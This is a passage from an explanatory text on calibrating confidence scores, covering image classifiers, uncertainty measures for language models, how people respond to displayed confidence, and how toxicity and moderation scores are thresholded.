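*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a case from satellite images in which temperature scaling did almost nothing. The temperature was chosen using clear images, but the test images had artificial clouds. Under moderate cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average in both cases. Under heavier cloud, temperature scaling made the ECE slightly worse but improved the logarithmic score. Replacing the model's last layer with one designed to express uncertainty roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

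The problem extends beyond images to graph neural networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Researchers have designed calibration methods specifically for these networks, but *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that all of them fail in the same way as ordinary temperature scaling once the data shift, because their developers fitted and tested them on data from a single source.

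A user's options depend on what has changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes the possible changes in a study of language models as judges of answers in different subject areas.

- The mix of inputs may change while the chance of a correct answer for any given input stays the same. Weighting the calibration cases, as for the guarantees on thresholds, can then work, provided that the set contains cases like the new ones.
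- The base rate may change while each class looks the same as before. The base-rate correction for probabilities handles this case.
- The relation between inputs and correct answers may itself change. The old labels are then misleading, and the user needs new ones.

According to the paper, one failed attempt at weighting does not show that the relation has changed, because the estimated weights may have been wrong.

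Some methods prepare for dataset shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes one that uses each image's energy score to calculate a separate temperature for it. The method learns how to calculate these temperatures partly from images unrelated to the task. An image unlike the training data can then get a higher temperature than a familiar one.

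Turning scores into probabilities can correct a classifier's confidence, but it can't recover an answer that the input no longer contains. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* distinguishes shifts that change how an input looks from those that remove evidence, such as missing frames in a video. If the frames that show what happened are gone, a well-calibrated system should be close to guessing, and its confidence should be low.

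### Better calibration, worse error detection

Developers can also improve calibration during training, with methods that discourage the network from becoming overconfident. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that popular methods of this kind often made the MSP worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Their results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 included these:

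| Training | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.76% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.93% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.70% |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Label smoothing, which softens the labels, lowered the AUROC the most, to 81.89%. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell less, from 85.00% with ordinary training to 84.03% with mixup and 82.85% with label smoothing.

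Error detection works best when correct and wrong predictions have clearly different scores. The ECE is lowest when confidence matches accuracy in every group of predictions, for example when 90% of those with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. It can therefore be zero even if correct and wrong predictions have the same score. Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to 90 correct predictions and 0.90 to ten wrong ones. It ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, but its ECE is about 0.10. If a training method pushes all 100 scores to 0.90, the ECE falls to zero, but the scores no longer separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

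According to Zhu and colleagues, something similar but milder happens in real networks. The training methods lower the confidence of all predictions, including easy and correct ones, which erases information about how hard each example is. With label smoothing, the scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped more. This fits Cattelan and Silva's suspicion that softened labels caused the poor rankings they had to repair.

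Rescaling the finished scores is safer than changing the training. In the example with 100 predictions, isotonic regression would turn 0.99 into 1 and 0.90 into 0, which gives perfect calibration and keeps the perfect ranking. Zhu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on their networks, and it made error detection slightly worse. Even the best possible temperature, chosen on the test data, barely improved it. The large gain for EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't contradict this result, because that network was underconfident to begin with.

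Training can also improve calibration and the separation of correct from wrong predictions together. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that look for network weights whose performance barely changes when the weights shift slightly. They reasoned that a correct prediction that survives such shifts should have a larger margin over the other classes than a wrong one. On the same 110-layer network, the combination lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised the AUROC from 90.76% to 93.76%.

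## Confidence scores for language models

A language model can write too many different texts to treat each one as a class. But a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs only two classes, right and wrong. Confidence scores for language models are scores for this two-class problem, so the AUROC, the ECE and the cost formulas apply to them as they do to a fraud detector's scores.

The labels are harder to get for free text, though. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against the key, but researchers often judge a free-text answer by comparing it with a reference text. One measure, Rouge-L, rewards words that appear in both texts in the same order. It gives "She was not born in Paris" a score of 0.91 when the reference is "She was born in Paris". Researchers then choose a cutoff above which an answer counts as right, and that choice can determine which confidence score looks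 best. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a set of trivia questions and found that the log-likelihood of the answer ranked answers worse than the rival scores when the cutoff was below 0.2, and better than all of them when it was above 0.8.

### Four scores for one answer

A model writes an answer token by token and gives each token a probability. Adding up the logarithms gives the sequence log-likelihood of an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens to a question $x$:

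$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln P(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It is never above zero and has no lower limit. Its exponential, the sequence probability, lies between zero and one. Ye and colleagues used the same sum with the sign reversed in their function-calling study.

A correct answer can have a low sequence probability simply because the model could have worded it in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to avoid this. The user samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups those that imply each other. If group $m$ has a share $p_m$ of the probability, then

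$$\text{SE} = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m.$$

To compute P(True), the user shows the model its own answer in a follow-up prompt, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. The user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even with services that return only text.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. In ten samples it writes "Sydney" three times, "It is Sydney" three times and "Canberra" four times. The scores in this invented example might be:

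| Score | Range | Value | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | No lower limit, up to 0 | −1.20 | The chance of writing exactly "Sydney" (0.30) |
| Semantic entropy | 0 upwards | 0.67 | How far the ten answers differ in meaning |
| P(True) | 0 to 1 | 0.97 | The chance of writing "True" after the follow-up prompt |
| Stated percentage | 0 to 100 | 95 | Text that the model wrote |

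None of these numbers is necessarily the probability that "Sydney" is correct. The sequence probability depends on the wording, and it can be high for a widespread misconception. P(True) is the probability of a word, and it matches the frequency of correct answers only if training happened to make it match. Semantic entropy isn't specific to one answer. It would still be 0.67 if the model had answered "Canberra", so it can't help a user choose between the two.

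All four can still be useful for ranking answers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared many scores on question answering, summaries and translation. It measured ranking by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how the average quality of the remaining answers changes as a user rejects the most uncertain ones. PRR is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

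For two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, the best score depended on the length of the answer. The sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 on answers of one or two characters but only 0.26 on the longest answers (more than 210 characters). The PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.44, while that of a score based on the average similarity between sampled answers hardly changed (0.64 and 0.63). P(True) was usually no better than random. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that these models were too small for self-checking, since earlier work found that it works better in large models.

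### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues object that researchers can't compare such scores directly, partly because their ranges differ. In their test with GPT-3.5, two scores based on the similarity of sampled answers stayed between 0 and 1, but semantic entropy reached values above 100, which the ECE can't use because it requires values between 0 and 1.

Scores with the same name can have different ranges. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) gives semantic entropy a maximum of $\ln n$ for $n$ sampled answers, which is 2.30 for ten. This version treats the groups of answers with the same meaning as the only possibilities, so their shares add up to one. The LM-Polygraph library instead uses the sequence probabilities without normalising them. If ten answers all agree in meaning but their wordings have a total probability of 0.02, the first version gives 0 and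 the second gives $-\ln 0.02$, or 3.9. For long answers, whose exact wordings are extremely improbable, the second version can easily give values above 100. This may explain the values that Huang and colleagues found.

Rank-calibration avoids the problem of ranges by asking only that expected correctness fall as uncertainty rises. If an answer's uncertainty is among the lowest 10%, its expected correctness should be among the highest 10%. Let $\text{reg}(u)$ be the average correctness of answers with uncertainty $u$, and let $U$ and $U'$ be the uncertainties of two randomly chosen answers. The rank-calibration error is

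$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\,\Bigl|\,P_{U'}\bigl(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)\bigr) - P_{U'}\bigl(U' \le U\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

Correctness doesn't have to be 0 or 1, so a researcher can use Rouge-L values without choosing a cutoff. To estimate the RCE, Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty, divide them into equal groups and compare each group with the others. Here is a small invented example with five groups.

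| Average uncertainty | Share correct | Other groups with lower uncertainty | Other groups with more correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 130 | 0.40 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The estimated RCE is the average gap, 0.10. Dividing every uncertainty score by 130 would put the scores between 0 and 1 and leave the RCE at 0.10.

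The next table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat on three sets of questions, with Rouge-L as the measure of correctness. Lower values are better. Eccentricity measures how widely the sampled answers spread when similar answers are placed close together.

| Score | Range | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0 upwards | 0.211 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 upwards | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.051 |
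| One minus average similarity | 0 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.027 |
| Eccentricity | 0 to 1 | 0.227 | 0.304 | 0.204 |

Eccentricity was the worst of the four scores on every set of questions, even though it ranges from 0 to 1. The best score varied between sets. These results are for a 2023 model, and the scores may rank differently for its successors.

### What the rank-calibration error leaves out

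The RCE doesn't measure how often the answers are right. If every share in the five-group example were a tenth as large, from 0.09 down to 0.04, the model would be nearly useless, but the RCE would still be 0.10.

The measure also ignores the size of the differences. Changing the 0.70 in the second group to 0.79 would make the misordering harmless, but the RCE wouldn't change. Five groups with shares of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 would get a perfect RCE of 0, although the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

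Uninformative scores can have very different RCEs. Huang and colleagues point out that a continuous score unrelated to correctness has an RCE of 0.5. But a score with the same value for every answer has an RCE of 0, because both probabilities in the formula are then 1. When RCE is estimated from groups, a score of pure noise gets about a third if there are many groups, because the groups' shares differ only by chance and their order is random. Eccentricity's 0.304 on SQuAD is therefore only slightly better than noise.

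Huang and colleagues consider the case where each answer is either right or wrong. They prove that for every rank-calibrated uncertainty score, there is a strictly decreasing function that turns it into a calibrated confidence score. That function is $\text{reg}$, so finding it requires labelled answers. They also prove that for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. A low RCE therefore doesn't show that the confidence values are calibrated.

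Monotone rescaling can't correct a poor rank-calibration error (RCE), but histogram binning can, because it may change the order of groups of scores. Huang and colleagues used it to reduce the RCE of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.047, with correctness measured by METEOR, which also compares an answer with a reference text.

### Confidence as expected quality

Vashurin and colleagues accept that raw scores rank answers well, but warn that the scores "can be confusing to the end user". They think a confidence score should lie between zero and one and indicate the expected quality of the answer. LM-Polygraph offers four ways to convert a raw score into a confidence score, all of which need a calibration set.

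- Linear scaling reverses the sign and applies min-max scaling.
- Quantile scaling gives each answer the share of calibration scores that were more uncertain.
- Binned scaling gives it the average quality of the calibration answers in its bin.
- Isotonic scaling fits a falling curve to quality. It uses a variant of isotonic regression that replaces flat steps with sloping lines, so that different scores don't end up tied.

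The table applies them to the five groups, treating each group's average as a single score.

| Uncertainty | Share correct | Linear | Quantile | Binned | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 130 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

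On average, the linear values differ from the share of correct answers by 0.16, the quantile values by 0.26 and the isotonic values by 0.04. The binned values match exactly because they are copies of the shares. They are also higher for the third group than for the second, which might be a real pattern or chance variation in the calibration set.

Vashurin and colleagues measured how each method changed the PRR. In this selection from their results, a positive number means the converted score ranked answers better than the raw one.

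| Raw score | Linear | Quantile | Binned | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.041 | 0.000 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.023 | 0.000 |
| P(True) | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.784 | +0.001 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.375 | 0.000 |
| Eccentricity, by shared words | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.092 | −0.031 |

The three order-preserving methods changed almost nothing. P(True) probably gained so much because answers with a high P(True) were often worse than others, and binning could reverse that order. The number of distinct meanings takes only a few whole-number values, so its bins may have been too crude.

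Vashurin and colleagues measured calibration by the average squared difference between confidence and answer quality. On this measure, binned and isotonic scaling clearly beat the other two methods for almost every raw score. If quality is either 0 or 1, the measure is the Brier score, which also rewards good ranking. But linear and isotonic scaling give nearly the same ranking, so the difference between them must come mostly from calibration. On this evidence isotonic scaling is the best of the four methods, and Vashurin and colleagues also recommend it.

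"Expected quality" depends on how quality is measured. Summaries by Mistral 7B averaged 0.23 on Rouge-L and 0.07 on AlignScore, which uses another language model to compare the facts in two texts. Isotonic confidences for the same summaries would average about 0.23 if fitted to Rouge-L and about 0.07 if fitted to AlignScore, and neither figure is the probability that a summary is accurate. The LM-Polygraph documentation more modestly describes its converted scores as "estimates of relative output quality".

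Calibration also depends on the choice of tasks. Mistral 7B's translations from French averaged 0.84 on AlignScore. If a developer fits one curve to translations and summaries together, as Vashurin and colleagues did in their calibration test, the resulting confidence can be right on average but too low for translations and too high for summaries.

### How the bounds change the reported ECE

To compute an ECE for an entropy score, researchers must first rescale the score to between zero and one. Many use linear scaling, $1 - \text{SE}/B$, where $B$ is either the theoretical maximum or the largest value in the data. The choice of $B$ can change the ECE considerably.

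| Semantic entropy | Share correct | Confidence, $B = \ln 10$ | Confidence, $B$ = largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| **ECE** | | **0.07** | **0.14** |

Using the theoretical bound halves the ECE here, although the model, answers and ranking are the same. But if the shares of correct answers were 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, the ECE would be 0.17 with the theoretical bound and 0.09 with the observed bound. The theoretical bound also depends on the number of samples. With 20 answers per question and the same entropies, $B$ would be $\ln 20$, and the ECE in the table would be 0.14 again.

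An ECE calculated in this way partly measures how well a straight line from 1 to 0 fits the data. Fitting an isotonic curve to each score on separate labelled answers would give a fairer comparison.

Dong and colleagues report ECEs for a new entropy score that accounts for implication and contradiction between answers. Semantic entropy treats "in the 1920s" and "in 1926" as different answers, although both can be right. The new score moves the probability of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, then computes the entropy $E$ of the resulting distribution. It multiplies $E$ by $1 + d$, where $d$ is the share of pairs among the remaining answers that contradict each other. The following results compare the new score with semantic entropy for the model Falcon-7b-instruct.

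| Questions | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, new score | ECE, semantic entropy | ECE, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.087 | 0.151 |
| SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.201 | 0.098 |

The new score ranks answers slightly better on TriviaQA but has a much higher ECE, and on SQuAD it does better on both measures. Dong and colleagues state that their score was most often the best calibrated under both theoretical and observed bounds. This consistency makes the overall comparison more credible, but the individual ECEs still depend on the scaling.

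The theoretical maximum of the new score is $(1+d)\ln n$, which differs between questions. Dividing each question's score by its own maximum would give $E/\ln n$, so the penalty for contradictions would cancel out. Dividing every score by $2\ln n$, the largest value possible for any question, would keep both the penalty and the ranking.

### Normalising the probabilities of answer labels

For a multiple-choice question, a user can use the probability of an answer's label, such as "A", as the model's confidence in that answer. The model may also give probability to tokens that aren't labels. Suppose it gives 0.30 to "A", 0.06 to "B" and 0.02 each to "C" and "D", with the other 0.60 on words such as "The". Dividing by the total for the labels, 0.40, raises the confidence in "A" from 0.30 to 0.75.

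Normalising the label probabilities makes sense if the 0.60 probability outside the labels only reflects how the model would have begun its sentence. If the model would instead have written "None of these", a confidence of 0.75 doesn't reflect its uncertainty about all four options. Normalising changes little if the labels have 99.9% of the probability.

Normalising can also change how questions rank by confidence, because the total probability on the labels differs between questions. If a second question has a probability of 0.60 on "A" and the rest on the other labels, it ranks above the first question before normalising (0.60 against 0.30) and below it afterwards (0.60 against 0.75).

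In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) normalised the label probabilities in a large test of language models. They also compared four prompt wordings to find the one that put the most probability on the labels, which reduces the need for normalisation.

They found a more serious problem in models trained further to follow instructions, as models usually are. Many of these models put nearly all the probability on one label, whether or not it is right. The further training made calibration worse in most model families, though not in Mistral's. OpenAI had already reported this effect for GPT-4 in 2023. Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one label. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, and their label probabilities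 stayed more spread out and better calibrated.

A low ECE can hide such a collapse, as it does for the unvarying rain forecast in the first section. Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration can't recover information that the scores no longer contain, which is true if the scores are equal. But scores of 0.9999 and 0.999999, which look identical on a chart, have log-odds of 9.2 and 13.8. If errors are more common at the lower score, recalibration could still use the difference, so a developer should check the AUROC before discarding the scores.

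### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

Müller and colleagues also tested confidence scores for long answers to questions in science and mathematics. The full benchmark has 685,000 responses from up to 20 models with openly available weights. It doesn't cover the largest commercial models, so its results may not apply to them.

Stated percentages clustered at a few high values, and for models trained to follow instructions they showed no relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially the gpt-oss family on the hardest questions. P(True) was often close to 1 for both right and wrong answers, as expected if the model puts nearly all its probability on one token in the follow-up prompt too.

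A third score, claim-conditioned probability, had the opposite fault. It multiplies together the confidences for every token, so long answers score near 0. At 0.99 per token, an answer of 2,403 tokens, the average length on the hardest set of questions, would score about 0.00000000003. In the earlier tests by Vashurin and colleagues, it was usually the best score for spotting false claims in biographies. Those claims were short, so far fewer confidences were multiplied.

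Stated percentages have also done better elsewhere. Vashurin and colleagues compared the percentages GPT-4o-mini gave under several prompts with scores based on agreement between samples. The table gives the best PRR for each kind of score.

| Questions | Stated percentage | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 0.28 | 0.36 |

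In this test, the percentages were useful for ranking answers, whether or not they matched how often the answers were correct. Picking the best of several prompts after seeing the results makes the percentages look somewhat better than they would in practice.

The only well-calibrated score in the 2026 benchmark was answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same final answer. In the example with Australia's capital, "Sydney" would get 0.6. Müller and colleagues suggest that it works better because it compares separate attempts, while the other scores come from a single attempt. They haven't tested this explanation.

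Their summary chart correlates confidence with accuracy across bins, which is a lenient test. If every confidence were exactly 0.2 too high, the correlation would still be 1. The plots of confidence against accuracy are therefore stronger evidence for answer consistency, and they show close agreement between the two.

Agreement can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. If all ten responses wrongly name Sydney, the confidence is still 1. With ten samples, the score also can't fall between 0.9 and 1, and generating them takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Each benchmark question had a single option or number as its answer, so a program could easily tell which responses agreed. Agreement between votes was little help in the *SCOPE* study, so a user with a new task should test the score on labelled cases first.

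Müller and colleagues left out semantic entropy and other unnormalised scores because measuring calibration requires values between zero and one. Isotonic scaling could have mapped these scores to that range, given a calibration set. P(True) was already in that range but was still badly calibrated.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better percentages. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence has no effect on it. Subtracting the Brier penalty changes that. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability $p$ and it states a confidence of $q$. The expected reward is then

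$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best choice is $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The incentive to state the true probability $p$ is weak near certainty. At $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1 earns only 0.20. At $p = 0.95$, the two rewards are 0.9025 and 0.90, so training would do little to stop the model from always rounding up to 1.

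The logarithmic score penalises false certainty much more, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than the model's best answer. If the best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with a stated confidence of 0.3 has an expected total of $0.30 - 0.61 = -0.31$, where 0.30 is the expected reward for correctness and $-0.61$ is the expected logarithmic score. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets exactly 0.

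## How people and safety systems act on the number

A doctor who sees "8 times out of 10" next to an AI's suggested diagnosis might accept it, and a website might automatically hide every comment that a classifier scores above 0.8. Even a well-calibrated score can lead to a bad decision if the doctor has no better alternative to the AI's diagnosis, or if the website's operators misunderstand what the score measures.

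### Showing people a calibrated confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they worked through 40 more, guessing first and then choosing between their own guess and a classifier's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the participants also saw the classifier's confidence, for example that it was correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people.

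The classifier was well calibrated. Each participant got eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so the average confidence was about 75%. The classifier was right on 75% of the cases.

When the classifier's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the number chose the classifier's answer more often than those who didn't. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it slightly less often. Participants who didn't see the number relied on the classifier about equally in every confidence band. Showing the confidence had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the classifier's answer.

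The final answers, however, were no more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and did worse than the classifier in every confidence band, including the lowest. Low confidence was a correct sign that the classifier might be wrong, but participants' own guesses on those cases were no better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this overlap in hard cases explains the result, and their data fit that explanation. The experiment could also have missed a small gain, since it compared only 36 people who saw the confidence with 36 who didn't.

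The effect of acting on a confidence score can depend a lot on the person using it. Suppose an AI has high confidence in half its cases and low confidence in the other half, and a specialist and a novice both accept its answer only when its confidence is high.

| | AI alone | Specialist | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on high-confidence cases | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on low-confidence cases | 55% | 70% | 50% |
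| Overall accuracy when working with the AI | 75% | 82.5% | 72.5% |

The specialist and the AI together do better than either alone, but the novice and the AI, following the same rule with the same calibrated number, do worse than the AI alone. A hospital that refers its classifier's least certain scans to a doctor should therefore measure the doctor's accuracy on those scans, because it may be much lower than on ordinary scans.

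Giving people information that the classifier lacks doesn't always help either. Zhang and colleagues told half of the participants each person's marital status while withholding it from the classifier, and this made no significant overall difference. Without marital status, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it probably gave the participants little to add.

A follow-up experiment replaced the confidence with a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the classifier's guess. Participants then relied on the classifier about equally at every confidence level, as if they had been shown nothing. Only nine people saw the chart, so this is weak evidence by itself. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar result by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more recommendations but didn't improve performance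 more than showing confidence alone did.

Newer experiments have had mixed results on how much attention people pay to the number. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence came to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer to a question, and its effect depended considerably on the quality of the AI's explanation. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. Someone who reads an answer and an explanation can judge whether they make sense, whereas someone who sees only a guess about a stranger's income has little to judge it by except the confidence.

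### When the displayed confidence is wrong

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and repeatedly had to predict whether its answer was correct. For some participants the AI was overconfident, for others it was underconfident, and for a third group higher confidence meant a lower chance of being correct. Participants improved steadily in all of these conditions.

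The backwards condition resembles an uncertainty score mislabelled as confidence. Its scores are in reverse order, but they contain as much information as correctly ordered ones, and participants learned to use them. So people could probably also learn what a raw score of 14 means if they saw enough cases.

*Learning to Trust* raises the possibility that designers could tolerate more miscalibration if users can correct for it. This seems reasonable for a weather app, whose users find out the next day whether it rained. It is a poor basis for designing a system that clears medical scans, because a doctor may never learn that a scan was cleared by mistake. An update to the classifier can also make the correction users have learned obsolete without their noticing.

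Seeing an AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in their own decisions. In a randomised experiment, reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that users' confidence moved towards the AI's, and that the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when users learned immediately whether each decision was correct. This influence undermines the natural rule of overruling the AI only when one's own confidence is higher than the AI's. An overconfident AI may make its users overconfident too, which makes their confidence a worse guide to when they should overrule it.

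People can nevertheless make more accurate final decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is, as they did in an earlier experiment described in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). This is probably because people often reject advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. In the census task, for example, accepting every answer would have made participants 75% accurate, so any message that made them accept more answers would have helped.

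*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. Hedging lowers reliance on all answers and exaggeration raises it, so hedging helps only if people were relying on the AI too much, and exaggeration only if they were relying on it too little.

### Frequencies, percentages and words

Zhang and colleagues wrote "times out of 10" because earlier research had suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They tested no other format, so their experiment doesn't show whether a percentage, a word such as "likely" or a raw score would have worked as well.

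Their format loses information near certainty because they rounded confidence to the nearest tenth. Confidences of 0.96 and 0.999 both become "10 times out of 10", but the first implies 40 times as many errors as the second. This matters little for guessing incomes, but on a medical scan it would be dangerous to tell people that the system is never wrong. Writing 0.999 as "1 error in 1,000" keeps the difference and still uses a frequency. A word such as "likely" loses more information, since two readers may take it to mean different percentages.

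### What a toxicity score means

The exact meaning of a score matters more when a program uses it than when a person does, because programs usually apply a fixed threshold and have no chance to learn from experience. For Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is, Google's developer software returns the score as a probability by default. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines the percentage as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. Perspective API's website defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

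On this definition, more readers would object to a comment that scores 0.9 than to one that scores 0.6, but the first comment isn't necessarily worse. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that only some readers understand.

The definition is also ambiguous. A score of 0.6 may be a confident estimate that 60% of readers would object, or it may reflect uncertainty about whether nearly everyone or nearly no one would. In the first case, the site has to decide how many offended readers are too many, and one moderator's opinion won't settle that. In the second, a moderator who understands the comment could resolve the doubt in seconds.

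Readers often disagree about how toxic a comment is. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of comments, including about whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform. Overall, they rated 53% of the comments not toxic, 39% slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% very or extremely toxic. A score calibrated for one group of readers can therefore be wrong for another, even if the classifier interprets every comment correctly.

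Scores can also shift with language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German texts much higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages. On average, a site would have moderated four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets. A site with one threshold for all languages therefore treats German speakers more strictly. A higher threshold for German would fix this if the German scores were too high but in the right order. A single ranking of all the site's comments would still put harmless German comments above nastier English ones.

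Many sites use a single threshold. *Toxic Comments* describes the one in Talk, the Coral Project's software for comment sections, which is 0.8 by default. If a comment scores higher, its author sees a warning and can rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, Talk hides it until a moderator decides whether to publish it, and shows the moderator a "Toxic Probability Score".

This is a sensible use of an imperfect score, since the worst outcome for a polite commenter is a delay. But rewriting makes the score less reliable. Some commenters will remove the insult, while others will look for a wording that is just as insulting but scores 0.79. Nobody calibrated the score on comments reworded to get under the threshold, so moderators should expect some of them to be worse than their scores indicate.

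### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI's current guide no longer warns against reading its moderation scores as probabilities. But it doesn't call them probabilities or give calibration results, so the missing warning isn't evidence that they can now be read that way. A developer who needs a probability still has to label some posts and fit a calibration curve. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's guardrail software, calls the scores "calibrated", but a developer would need to test that claim before relying on it.

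The definition of the score has also changed. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* preserves the older wording, in which a score was the model's confidence that a text violated OpenAI's policy for a category. It is now the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. A newspaper report about a massacre contains violence but might not violate any policy, so a high score could be right under the new definition and wrong under the old one.

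OpenAI also returns a yes-or-no flag with each set of scores. In the forum post *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user asks why an image was flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. The threshold need not be 0.5. Even if the score were a true probability, under the cost formula it would make sense to flag at 0.35 whenever a miss is at least 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. The user wanted to publish harmless pictures of skulls and weapons, so a higher threshold might suit that site better.

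OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block. For example, a chatbot's refusal to help with a crime can trigger a flag because it discusses the crime.

### What an update does to a fixed threshold

An update to a moderation model can change which posts a threshold blocks, even if the new model ranks posts exactly as the old one did. If an update doubles the log-odds of every score, a post that scored 0.70 now scores 0.84, and a site that blocks everything above 0.8 starts blocking posts that used to score as little as 0.67. The AUROC stays the same, so the provider's own tests of ranking would show no difference. The site could restore its old behaviour by raising the threshold to 0.94.

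Real updates usually also change how posts rank, and then no threshold blocks exactly the same posts as before. A site can still limit the disruption by scoring a sample of recent posts with both versions, choosing the new threshold that blocks the same share as the old one, and asking moderators to check the posts on which the versions disagree. If the new version is better, moderators should agree with it on most of those posts.

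Developers can also put off the change by requesting a dated model by name. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" alongside "omni-moderation-latest", and the dated model should return the same scores for as long as OpenAI offers it.

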